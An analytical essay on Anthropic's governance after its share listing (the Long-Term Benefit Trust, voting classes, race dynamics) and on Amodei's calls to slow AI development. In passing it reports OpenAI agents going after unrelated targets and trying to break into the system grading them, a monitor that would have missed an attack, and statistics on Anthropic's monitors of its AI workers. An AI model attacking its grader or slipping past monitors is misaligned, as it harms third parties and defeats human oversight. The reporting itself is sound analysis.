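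Anthropic did not say who appointed Liddell, but loops infers that the Trust did, because every other seat is accounted for. The remaining directors are Dario Amodei; Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors elected before the listing.

The Trust has been slow to use its main power. Anthropic had said that the Trust would elect its first director in the autumn of 2023, but the first appointment it announced was Kreps, in May 2024. At that time, the company expected the Trust to have the right to elect three of the five directors by November 2024. Trust appointees did not become a majority until Narasimhan joined in April 2026, which was within the four years that Anthropic had originally promised. They lost that majority about five weeks later, when Kreps left in May, and the Trust had not replaced him by early October.

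Kreps's departure left the Trust with three of the six directors. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. So for at least four months, the Trust's three directors could not have outvoted Dario Amodei and the other two, even if all three had agreed. The Trust could have filled the vacant seat, and no investor or founder caused it to lose its majority.

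### Who votes on what since the listing

Anthropic now has five kinds of common stock. The table is based on the filing and Lichtenberg's (2026) *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total while the Class F share exists | Yes |
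| F | One share, held by a company that the founders own | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | One share, held by the Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

The founders' 50.1% of the vote decides resolutions that go to stockholders generally and elects some of the directors. The Trust elects the rest, and the founders' votes do not count in that election. The founders and the Trust can therefore choose the whole board between them, and public stockholders, according to the filing, "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

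The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before. To give them to the founders, the company had to ask its existing stockholders for approval, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

Seven people control the share: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann is not among them, but *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company said it was "still fair" to call him a co-founder. The seven vote the share as a block. If a majority of them cannot agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which in effect leaves the decision to the ordinary stockholders.

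The share separates control from ownership almost completely. Each of the seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit. That implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares, so the founders together own about a tenth of Anthropic. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave the group with about 2% of the company and the same 50.1% of the vote.

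The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. If four founders left, the share would survive, and any two of the remaining three would be a majority able to cast most of Anthropic's general votes.

Once the share is gone, the board will split into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, notes that companies once favoured this arrangement as a defence against hostile takeovers, because a buyer has to win more than one annual election to control the board. The Trust shares control with the founders until they leave, but its Class T share has no expiry date, so it will then have the most influence over the company.

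### Whether stockholders can end the Trust

The best-known critique is *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (Stein-Perlman, 2024). Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch, a site that followed AI companies' safety practices. He started from a detail Anthropic had disclosed. The company called the Trust an experiment and wanted a way to correct it, so it included a "failsafe" that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent.

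Anthropic did not say how large a supermajority was required. Stein-Perlman argued that nobody could judge the Trust without that number, because a few big investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough stock to reach it. He added that these investors might never need to vote, because trustees who knew that investors could abolish them might avoid doing anything investors disliked.

The drafting lawyers had described two other ways to change the Trust. One required the consent of the trustees and the stockholders. The other required the consent of the trustees and the directors, but it was available only until the Trust could elect a majority of the board, so it should now have lapsed. The supermajority needed for the failsafe was to rise as Anthropic gained experience and its technology grew more powerful.

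The filing largely removes the worry about Amazon and Google. Their Class N shares carry no votes except where the law requires them, and the two companies owned no voting shares in 2024 either. Amazon has also agreed to cap its stake at 12%, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, so outside investors cannot form a simple majority against them.

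The Trust is now safe from the outsiders Stein-Perlman feared, but the failsafe still exists. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them, even though the Trust oversees the work of both groups. That fits the share structure, which gives employees a special class of stock to vote on a short list of matters.

Whether that is a serious weakness depends on how the staff would vote in a crisis, which the filing can't show. Many of them joined Anthropic because they were worried about AI, and they might refuse to help the founders take power away from the Trust. Requiring their consent is a real check on the founders and better than letting them act alone. But employees also tend to trust leaders they know more than trustees they have never met, and most of them have a financial interest in the company's success.

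Under the filing, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit even if the Class T share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission. This protection is limited because the provisions leave directors to decide how to weigh public benefit against other interests.

### The agreement that nobody outside could read

Stein-Perlman's other main complaint was about secrecy. He could not think of how publishing the trust agreement would harm Anthropic much, unless the terms were weak and would embarrass it. He asked the company to explain how the Trust's powers could change, to promise to announce any changes, and to say what the Trust had done. He thought investors or others might reasonably have some power over the Trust, as long as the public could see how much.

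His inference was a little too quick, since companies often keep documents private out of habit or on their lawyers' advice. But Anthropic used the Trust for years as evidence that it would put safety ahead of profit, and people cannot give that evidence much weight if they cannot read the Trust's terms.

The complaint still applied two years later. In early October 2026, loops found that neither the trust agreement nor a related "Voting Agreement" was public. The Trust seemed to be a party to the Voting Agreement, which might therefore have bound the trustees to appoint particular directors. On 22 October, four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the Trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed.

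The filing was a large improvement. It has a chapter on the governance structure, includes warnings to investors about its risks, and makes clear which shares can outvote which. The listing also helps because companies with publicly traded stock must report charter amendments, so Anthropic could not remove the Class T share's votes without disclosing it.

It is still unclear whether the company must defer to the board on decisions such as the release of a powerful but risky model, and this may be the most important open question in practice. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement to do so. Since the RSP ordinarily leaves such decisions to management, the board has to learn of a problem in time and choose to step in.

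### How independent the trustees are

Anthropic picked the first trustees, and its leaders have a right to be consulted when the Trust chooses new ones. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees might help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

The consultation rule seems defensible on its own, since a body that oversees a company should know what the company thinks of a candidate. Management also cannot dismiss an inconvenient trustee, because trustees elect one another. But trustees who consult the same executives about every appointment, and depend on them for most of their information, may come to choose people those executives find easy to work with. One-year terms make this risk somewhat worse, since a stubborn trustee needs colleagues' votes every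 year.

The filing confirms that the trustees have no financial stake, but says only that the Trust is "intended to operate as an independent body". It also reveals that Anthropic will use an exemption for "controlled companies", those in which one holder can elect most of the board. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations. Because the Trust elects a majority of the board, Anthropic does not have to comply, and KSL reports that the company has put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and governance committee. The trustees still choose their own directors, but it is odd that having an independent Trust lets a founder sit on a committee from which the rules would otherwise exclude her.

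### What the trustees know about catastrophic risk

The filing describes trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four current trustees cover the last three subjects well, but none of them has made a career in AI safety, nor has any director the Trust has appointed. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic one day, but thinks it "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

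This was not the case at first, when Christiano and Matheny were trustees. In September 2026, Christiano joined the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic.

The trustees' backgrounds are more relevant than critics allow. Bernanke managed a financial crisis in which experts had underrated the danger, and he endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers who want AI development stopped. Stubbs advises the government on technical threats. Narasimhan runs a business that must persuade a regulator that a product is safe before selling it, and someone with years in that industry may be quicker than an AI researcher to notice a weak safety case. He and Liddell are the members of the board's safety and risk committee.

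Still, Anthropic's most important arguments about risk are technical, and even METR, whose staff assess such arguments for a living, was unsure how to read some of the evidence. A trustee who cannot assess an argument has to decide whom to believe, and most of the people offering an opinion work for Anthropic. Appointing one alignment researcher to the empty fifth seat would help a good deal, but the filing does not require the Trust to do so.

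### A body with no public disputes

The Trust has no public record of overruling management. It did not openly object when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, and it has not publicly removed a director. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company's assessment of its own progress, ends with a commentary by the Trust, where the trustees can at least disagree in print.

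The Trust's public silence is weak evidence of whether it constrains the company. Outsiders will see much the same thing whether a company changes its plans before its overseers have to block them or has overseers too weak to block anything. Anthropic also said in 2023 that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy. It intended the Trust for extreme events, and gave the example of making sure that the company's leaders assess future models for catastrophic risk instead of racing to be first to market.

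By that description, though, the loss of the pause commitment was a matter for the Trust. The trustees may have agreed with Karnofsky that the promise was a mistake. If they did, a short public statement of their reasons would have done Anthropic no harm, and it would have shown that someone without shares in the company had thought about the decision.

### Tracing a fight over a profitable model

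Suppose Anthropic finishes a model worth many billions of dollars a year. The founders want to sell it, but the Trust's four directors have read the risk assessment and want to wait six months.

If the Trust has filled all its seats and its directors agree, they win by four votes to three. If one seat is empty, they tie, and if one of the four changes sides, they lose. Dario Amodei would break the tie if the company has kept its old rule, although a dispute over his own job might count as a conflict of interest. The founders therefore need to win over only one of the four. They have better access to information and a good argument, since the company has huge computing bills and a rival may release a similar model next month.

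If the four directors held firm, the chief executive would have to obey, because Delaware law puts a company's affairs under the direction of its board. The board could replace him if he refused. The founders could use their 50.1% to pass a stockholder resolution or replace the three directors they already have, but not to remove the other four. Public stockholders could sue, but a public benefit corporation's directors have legal protection in this kind of case.

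The founders could next ask the trustees to remove the directors the trustees had elected. They would have every opportunity to make their case, but they could not compel the trustees to agree. If the trustees refused, the founders' only remaining formal option would be to persuade the employees to help them overrule the Trust. That would take time and would probably become public, and the delay might end before they finished.

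On paper, the answer is fairly encouraging. A united Trust and a full set of willing directors could delay a model against the founders' wishes, and the founders could reverse the delay only with their staff's support.

OpenAI's board had clear legal authority when it dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 for not being "consistently candid". Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust, not a dispute over safety, so the episode is not a direct precedent. But it shows that a board can vote to remove a chief executive and still fail to keep him out if the staff would rather follow him. Anthropic's employees could also threaten to leave, and they have a formal vote.

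The same structure could also work against caution. If the founders wanted to delay a model and the Trust's directors did not, those directors could overrule them. Dividing power between two groups protects safety only as well as the more determined group does, and the share classes don't settle which group that will be.

### The defence, and the comparison with OpenAI

Defenders can fairly say that few companies have attempted anything like this. In most companies, the people who can dismiss the directors also profit when the company rushes. Anthropic gave the power to elect most of its board to people who own no shares, and it kept that arrangement through a record share sale, when new investors might have been expected to resist it. The AI Safety Index gave Anthropic a B for governance, the highest mark any developer received in that domain.

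The founders' share also prevents a hedge fund from buying Anthropic's stock and forcing the company to drop an expensive safeguard, though critics tend to treat that share as a threat to the Trust. Founder control is not unusual. Lichtenberg cites data showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic differs in having a second body, the Trust, alongside its founders, while Meta has no equivalent to counter Mark Zuckerberg's votes.

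The claim that rivals have weaker checks is harder to support for OpenAI. Since its restructuring in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation has been able to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, not just a majority. State officials insisted on some of the terms. A memorandum with California's attorney general gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. California had leverage because a nonprofit already controlled OpenAI and wanted to restructure its business. Anthropic has had stockholders from the start, so it had no such restructuring to negotiate.

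OpenAI's arrangement has a serious flaw of its own, because many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such people "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation has tried to limit the problem. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board, and Christiano attends the commercial board's meetings without a vote. But the foundation also owns 26% of OpenAI, so it has a financial interest in the company's growth, whereas Anthropic's Trust has no such interest in Anthropic's.

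Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has overseers with no money at stake, but it lacks a committee like OpenAI's, which has written authority to stop a release. At both companies, the chief executive ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to sell. Anthropic's board could give its safety and risk committee the power to halt a release without changing the share structure, and the Trust's directors would have the votes to do this once they regain a majority.

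## Whether Anthropic speeds up the race

Even a strong Trust could only delay Anthropic's own models. If the company's success makes other developers hurry, everyone else may end up less safe despite its caution with those models. Some of Anthropic's early supporters thought it had ruled this out, because they believed it would never be the first to release a more capable model.

### What people thought Anthropic had promised

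Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, believed after talking to Dario Amodei that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier. After Moskovitz said so publicly, the pseudonymous writer Gwern described his own conversation with Amodei in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. As Gwern understood the plan, Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but sell only second-best ones, waiting for another company to raise the standard before catching up.

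Anthropic's early products fitted this description, since Claude 2 was clearly weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. Amodei also said in one podcast that Anthropic shouldn't be "racing ahead" or building much bigger models than other organisations. In another, he called the company relatively responsible because it had not caused the acceleration that followed ChatGPT.

Anthropic told investors something different in a pitch deck that later leaked. It predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Gwern thought both accounts could be true, because Anthropic could keep its best models unreleased and still be far enough ahead to discourage new competitors. That is possible, but investors would probably have taken "anyone" to include OpenAI.

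Anthropic never promised in writing to stay behind its competitors. In a 2023 statement of its views on safety, it said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. The RSP limited how far the company could scale without safeguards, but did not prevent it from being first. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who defended the RSP's pause commitment, says he never had the impression, even before he joined, that the company would refuse to advance the state of the art. Other employees have described holding back as a priority at the time rather than a commitment.

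The disagreement became public in March 2024, when Anthropic launched Claude 3 and advertised it as better than its competitors. Moskovitz and Gwern were recalling private conversations, and Gwern spoke up only after Moskovitz had. But both understood the same fairly specific plan from separate talks with the same man, which is hard to explain entirely as wishful thinking. Anthropic broke no written promise, but it benefited from a belief that made it easier for people worried about AI to support the company or work there, and it seems to have done little to correct that belief.

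Amodei now openly defends Anthropic's position at the front. He wrote to Nathan Calvin in October 2026 that the race to the top is "hugely more effective" when the company practising it is at the frontier, and that he had learned this repeatedly. Mowshowitz reproduces the post.

### Where the company stands now

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave it a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so Anthropic's five-point lead equaled roughly four months of progress at that rate. On 17 November, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newer model had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

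The company is also spending heavily rather than holding back. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports future spending commitments of about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic also has a team designing its own chips. Amodei told Calvin that such efforts predated his call for a slower pace.

Claude does a growing share of Anthropic's AI research and development. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September, gives three measures of what goes on inside a frontier developer. The best known is the share of this work that Claude "led", which rose from less than 1% in February to about 26% in August.

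The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the result on Epoch AI's six-level scale. "Led" is the second-highest level, at which the model does most of a task from a general instruction and a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI, but none of it was fully autonomous.

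There is some reason to doubt the result, because Anthropic used its own model to grade its model's contribution. A quarter of the work may also be much less than a quarter of the progress if people still make the most important decisions. The same caution applies to Anthropic's claim in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. But generous grading alone can't explain a rise in the model's share of the work from under 1% to 26% in six months, unless the grading changed.

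### Whether powerful AI arrives sooner

These figures show that Anthropic is moving fast. To show that it shortens timelines (the time left until AI reaches some dangerous level), a critic also has to show that the rest of the field would be slower without it.

One crude test of Anthropic's effect on the race is how long the next company took to match its models. In November it took little more than a week. Amodei says the gap was wider earlier in the year, when Anthropic's Mythos models gave it a lead of several months. By this measure, Anthropic brings forward the best available model by between a week and a few months, which is small compared with the years it may take to make such systems safe.

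The test assumes that everyone else would have done the same things without Anthropic, which is unlikely. Its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and improved OpenAI's models. Some of its investors would have backed other AI companies, and Google would have had more money and chips for its own models. Advanced chips are in limited supply, so rivals would probably have bought many of the ones Anthropic uses now. Anthropic's effect on the race is therefore smaller than its size suggests.

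The argument about chips gets weaker over several years, because suppliers with hundreds of billions of dollars in firm orders will build more factories, data centres and power plants than they otherwise would, and the extra capacity will be available to anyone. Some critics also think that the founders' earlier research at OpenAI, together with the founding of a third strong competitor, shortened timelines considerably, while Anthropic's current technical work adds only a little because the company shares few of its methods.

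Anthropic probably shortens timelines, though nobody has measured well by how much. Its spending seems a better reason for concern than its benchmark records.

### Whether rivals race harder

The week-long gap in November also leaves out a possible effect on OpenAI, which might have spent longer on GPT-6.2 Astra if no competitor had been about to take the record.

Even a company with no interest in catastrophic risk has reasons to delay a model, such as fixing bugs and avoiding embarrassing security flaws. Those delays are more expensive when the company could lose customers to a competitor. Anthropic is one of only two or three companies that can put this kind of pressure on OpenAI, so its presence may matter more than a tenth or eleventh developer's would.

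The race would exist without Anthropic, however. ChatGPT set off the rush of late 2022 while Anthropic was still keeping its own chatbot off the market, and Amodei has argued that Google's reaction mattered perhaps ten times as much as anything else. OpenAI, Google, xAI and several Chinese companies would still be competing if Anthropic closed tomorrow. The plausible charge is that Anthropic intensified the race.

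Anthropic's public statements may add to the pressure to race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that while Amodei was calling for a slower pace, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Every competitor, and every government without a frontier developer of its own, can see from a figure like that how much it stands to lose by coming second.

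Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a related objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He compares openly nationalist calls for America to win the AI race with a gentler plan in which careful companies go as fast as they can, then use their lead to make the technology safe. He much prefers the gentler plan's tone but thinks the two amount to the same thing in practice. Both start from the belief that powerful AI is dangerous and that one's own side should therefore build it first. Nearly every AI developer can reason this way, because nearly every one trusts itself more than its rivals.

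Amodei denies that this is his plan. He writes that the race to the top does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long pseudonymous critique, CA23 (2026) infers from the company's conduct that it is doing roughly that. On CA23's reading, Anthropic will race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause to use its lead for alignment research, and then let AI improve itself the rest of the way. CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month by then. The tie in November fits that forecast, and so short a lead would leave little time for the research the plan depends on.

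Outsiders could learn more about the pressure on rivals from records of how OpenAI and Google chose their launch dates. If managers cut testing short because a new Claude was coming, the charge that Anthropic speeds up the race would be hard to deny. Without those records, researchers could compare how long rivals test their models when Anthropic is ahead and when it is behind. Little of either kind of evidence is public, so people who are sure of the size of this effect are mostly relying on their general view of how competition works.

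### Whether AI that builds AI is the danger itself

Anthropic's work on automating research might be dangerous even if it had no effect on how fast others move. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) quotes the joint protest that the Center signed before the share sale. The signatories object that Anthropic warns that recursive self-improvement could escape human control "yet races to build it first".

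Amodei accepts much of the premise. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He thinks this process, if left alone, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems, and that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

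His defence is that recursive self-improvement covers a wide range of activities. At the harmless end, AI companies have used models for years to write code that filters data. At the other end, a model builds its own successor, which builds another, with no person involved or able to follow the process. Amodei thinks that no company should do this, and that it may become possible soon. The 26% figure suggests that Anthropic is somewhere between the two ends and moving toward the second.

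A defender can say that OpenAI is also automating its research, so the danger would exist anyway. That is a fair answer to the claim about timelines, but a weaker answer to the risk of the process going wrong, because each laboratory that runs it adds another place where that can happen.

Suppose, for illustration, that two rivals each have a 5% chance of losing control of a system and that Anthropic, which is more careful, has a 2% chance. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.98), or about 11.6%. Without Anthropic it would be 1 − (0.95 × 0.95), or about 9.8%, so Anthropic's participation raises the total risk. But if Anthropic's example had cut each rival's risk from 6% to 5%, the chance without Anthropic would have been 1 − (0.94 × 0.94), which is also about 11.6%. Anthropic would have to cut its rivals' risk by more than that to reduce the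 total, and by more still to offset any extra speed it causes.

Nobody knows the real percentages, but the September measures give some idea of how Anthropic supervises its AI workers. One system checks what a model is about to do and can block it. In August it stopped about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions, or at least 20,000. Another checks completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review only the 50 or so most urgent.

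A low blocking rate could mean that the models behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. The second is a real possibility, because Anthropic found in its hacking investigation that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack. The company wants the outside evaluators now working in its offices to follow these figures, and they are best placed to judge whether supervision is keeping up with the automation.

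### The delay of Mythos

The best evidence that Anthropic will give up speed for safety is its delay in widely releasing Mythos, a family of models very good at finding flaws in software. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei said Anthropic first had models of this class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

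This decision was costly but probably useful. Defenders got several months to find and repair flaws before the public had the same tool. By October, Anthropic was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at attacking software. Others would therefore have had such a tool by about then whatever Anthropic did. Defenders had little time to prepare, which made the months Anthropic gave them more valuable.

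The delay slowed customers much more than it slowed Anthropic. A company can use a product in its own research while holding it back from customers, and the share of Anthropic's research led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August. The episode is good evidence that Anthropic will wait before selling something dangerous, but little evidence of whether it would wait before building it.

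Mowshowitz adds that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of the sacrifices Amodei lists, in ways that are not obvious to the public. He doesn't say which sacrifices he means, so it's unclear whether the Mythos delay is among them.

### How far rivals have followed Anthropic upward

If Anthropic speeds up the race somewhat and adds some risk of its own, its case depends on the "race to the top," the claim that its safety practices push rivals to improve theirs. That claim should be tested the same way as the critics' claims, by asking what rivals would have done anyway.

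Eleven other companies published safety frameworks after the RSP. *Two Anthropics* (2026), an essay on Anthropic's founding thesis, notes that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks share structural features with the RSP. But it adds that the companies may have developed them in parallel under similar pressure from regulators, which makes Anthropic's claim harder to disprove than it looks.

The dates offer a little evidence of Anthropic's influence. OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023, three months after the RSP and before any law required one. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks. Anthropic therefore has a decent claim to have influenced the earliest adopters, although METR was promoting the same idea to the whole industry. Its claim to have influenced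 later adopters is much weaker, because they had already made commitments to governments and could expect laws on the subject.

Anthropic may also have led rivals to lower their standards. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened their pledges to pause. In October 2024 Anthropic gave itself room to lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without them, and OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI followed Anthropic, since both companies faced the same competition, and it doesn't prove that Anthropic caused the spread of safety frameworks either. But anyone who credits Anthropic with that spread because of the timing should also blame it for the spread of this clause.

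Amodei says from his experience of hiring that rivals adopt a practice once recruits cite it as their reason for choosing Anthropic. This evidence is more direct because it describes how the influence works. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but warns that candidates who want to seem a good fit for Anthropic may name a practice they don't care much about, which gives the other company a false impression of how much it matters to recruits. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

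The most promising recent case is embedded evaluation. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outsiders employee-level access, and by mid-November OpenAI had announced agreements with four evaluators. But OpenAI had its own reasons. Its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, METR had already investigated that incident, and an accord promoted by the White House had called for similar steps across the industry. Anthropic may well have led OpenAI to act sooner or go further, though OpenAI might have done much the same anyway.

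With the hacking disclosures, however, OpenAI's came first and prompted Anthropic's. A company can evidently improve its rivals' conduct without being in first place at the time. After the White House accord, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Calvin complained about this and other remarks, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled them better. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei says that the race to the top still works from behind, but less powerfully.

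Most of the harm critics describe comes from being at the very front. A close second place would be better if it kept most of the influence and caused less of the acceleration. Mowshowitz makes roughly this argument, saying that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to also run a "race to the top" on safety, and so leads others to do both. He thinks the benefit doesn't justify the harm when the "top" is still far below what the danger requires.

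*Two Anthropics* proposes comparing how quickly new capabilities and safety practices spread between companies. It concludes, from evidence up to May 2026, that capabilities spread faster. Later events mostly support this. A Chinese developer nearly caught up with Mythos at hacking within eight months, whereas no rival has adopted Anthropic's old promise to pause, which Anthropic itself has dropped. Even CA23, who thinks the company's strategy is deeply flawed, grants that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. That seems right, though the improvements so far are mostly ones that require less sacrifice.

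### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published the first of two essays arguing that the whole industry should slow the growth of models' capabilities. He thinks the 2023 proposals to pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, and he writes that studying them for that purpose would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. He believes current models are good enough to learn from, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

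Amodei said he changed his mind because AI is playing a growing part in its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face. In that attack, a swarm of OpenAI's agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He told every frontier developer, including Anthropic, to act as if the incident had been its own.

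His plan had three steps. Each company would accept embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Companies could not complete the second by themselves, because some forms of coordination between competitors raise legal problems and need the government's help.

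Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that the leaders of other large companies backed the proposal within two days, and Karpf names Sam Altman and Elon Musk among those who welcomed it. Karpf mainly objects to the idea that such people should set the pace at all. He also notes that the man asking for a slowdown was leading the race, and a general slowdown would tend to keep the competitors in the same order.

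Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November with more detailed proposals for legislation and some steps Anthropic had taken on its own. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) describes most of these steps. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data.

| | What Anthropic does alone | What it wants from others |
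|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | Gives evaluators the access of employees | The same at every frontier developer |
| Using new models to improve later ones | Waits 14 days after training | A legal wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen |
| Training the next model | Delays pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January | Common limits on the pace of progress |
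| Foreign rivals | Refuses to sell to companies based in China | Talks with China, while keeping controls on chip exports |

Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on making models more capable to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens earlier. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and limited internal use of one model until after further testing. Amodei says no particular incident caused the delay to pretraining, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if progress on safety by January is not good enough. He adds that smaller-scale research will continue and make up some of the lost time, though "far from all".

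These are real sacrifices, and they address part of the complaint that the Mythos delay affected only customers. This is the first case in this list where Anthropic is holding back development as well as release.

The time gained would be small, however. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that the 14-day wait would gain Anthropic 84 days (6 × 14) if six more generations of Claude separate the start of full recursive self-improvement from the point where nobody can stop it, and if nothing else advances during each wait. He finds that pitiful, and calls even six generations an optimistic guess. On the same assumptions, the legal wait of 60 to 90 days would gain 360 to 540 days, which approaches the extra year or two that Amodei says he wants.

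Both totals are too high, because researchers can keep using the previous model during a wait, but the difference between them is still informative. By Amodei's estimate of how much time would help, the voluntary version gives too little time, and the version that might give enough depends on a law.

### Who goes first

Amodei supports the larger slowdown only if others take part. In the September essay, he said a coordinated approach would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage or America's lead.

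Häggström objects to the condition itself. He argues that if a company is on course to destroy the world, it should take any chance to delay that outcome, whether or not its competitors do the same. Leaders of several companies say that the industry should slow down, but none of these companies has offered to slow down substantially before the others agree, so each can truthfully say that it is waiting for the rest.

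Nate Soares of MIRI is less sure that a careful company must stop. In So8res (2026), *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he says he has no confident answer to whether someone may build a technology that threatens everyone if they can do it more safely than their competitors. But he thinks anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. By that standard, a chief executive who calls for a slowdown should be judged by how hard he works to bring it about. Amodei's essays and the steps Anthropic took alone count in his favour, but they are hard to reconcile with record spending on the race.

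The blogger Scott Alexander has made the best-known case against a company stopping before its rivals do, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander supports a global pause but doubts it will happen. Without one, he thinks much of humanity's remaining chance lies with careful companies at the frontier, and a company that has already stopped will not be there. Mowshowitz agrees that an extreme version of stopping could do harm in that case. He expects reasonable versions to help on balance even without a global pause, though he isn't certain.

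*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a middle course between continuing and quitting for good, the only two options in much of this argument. One developer stops its frontier training, moves the staff to alignment and products, and invites the others to join. If they don't, it starts training again. The company can define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. It also stays in business and keeps its researchers, so Alexander's objection is much weaker against this kind of pause.

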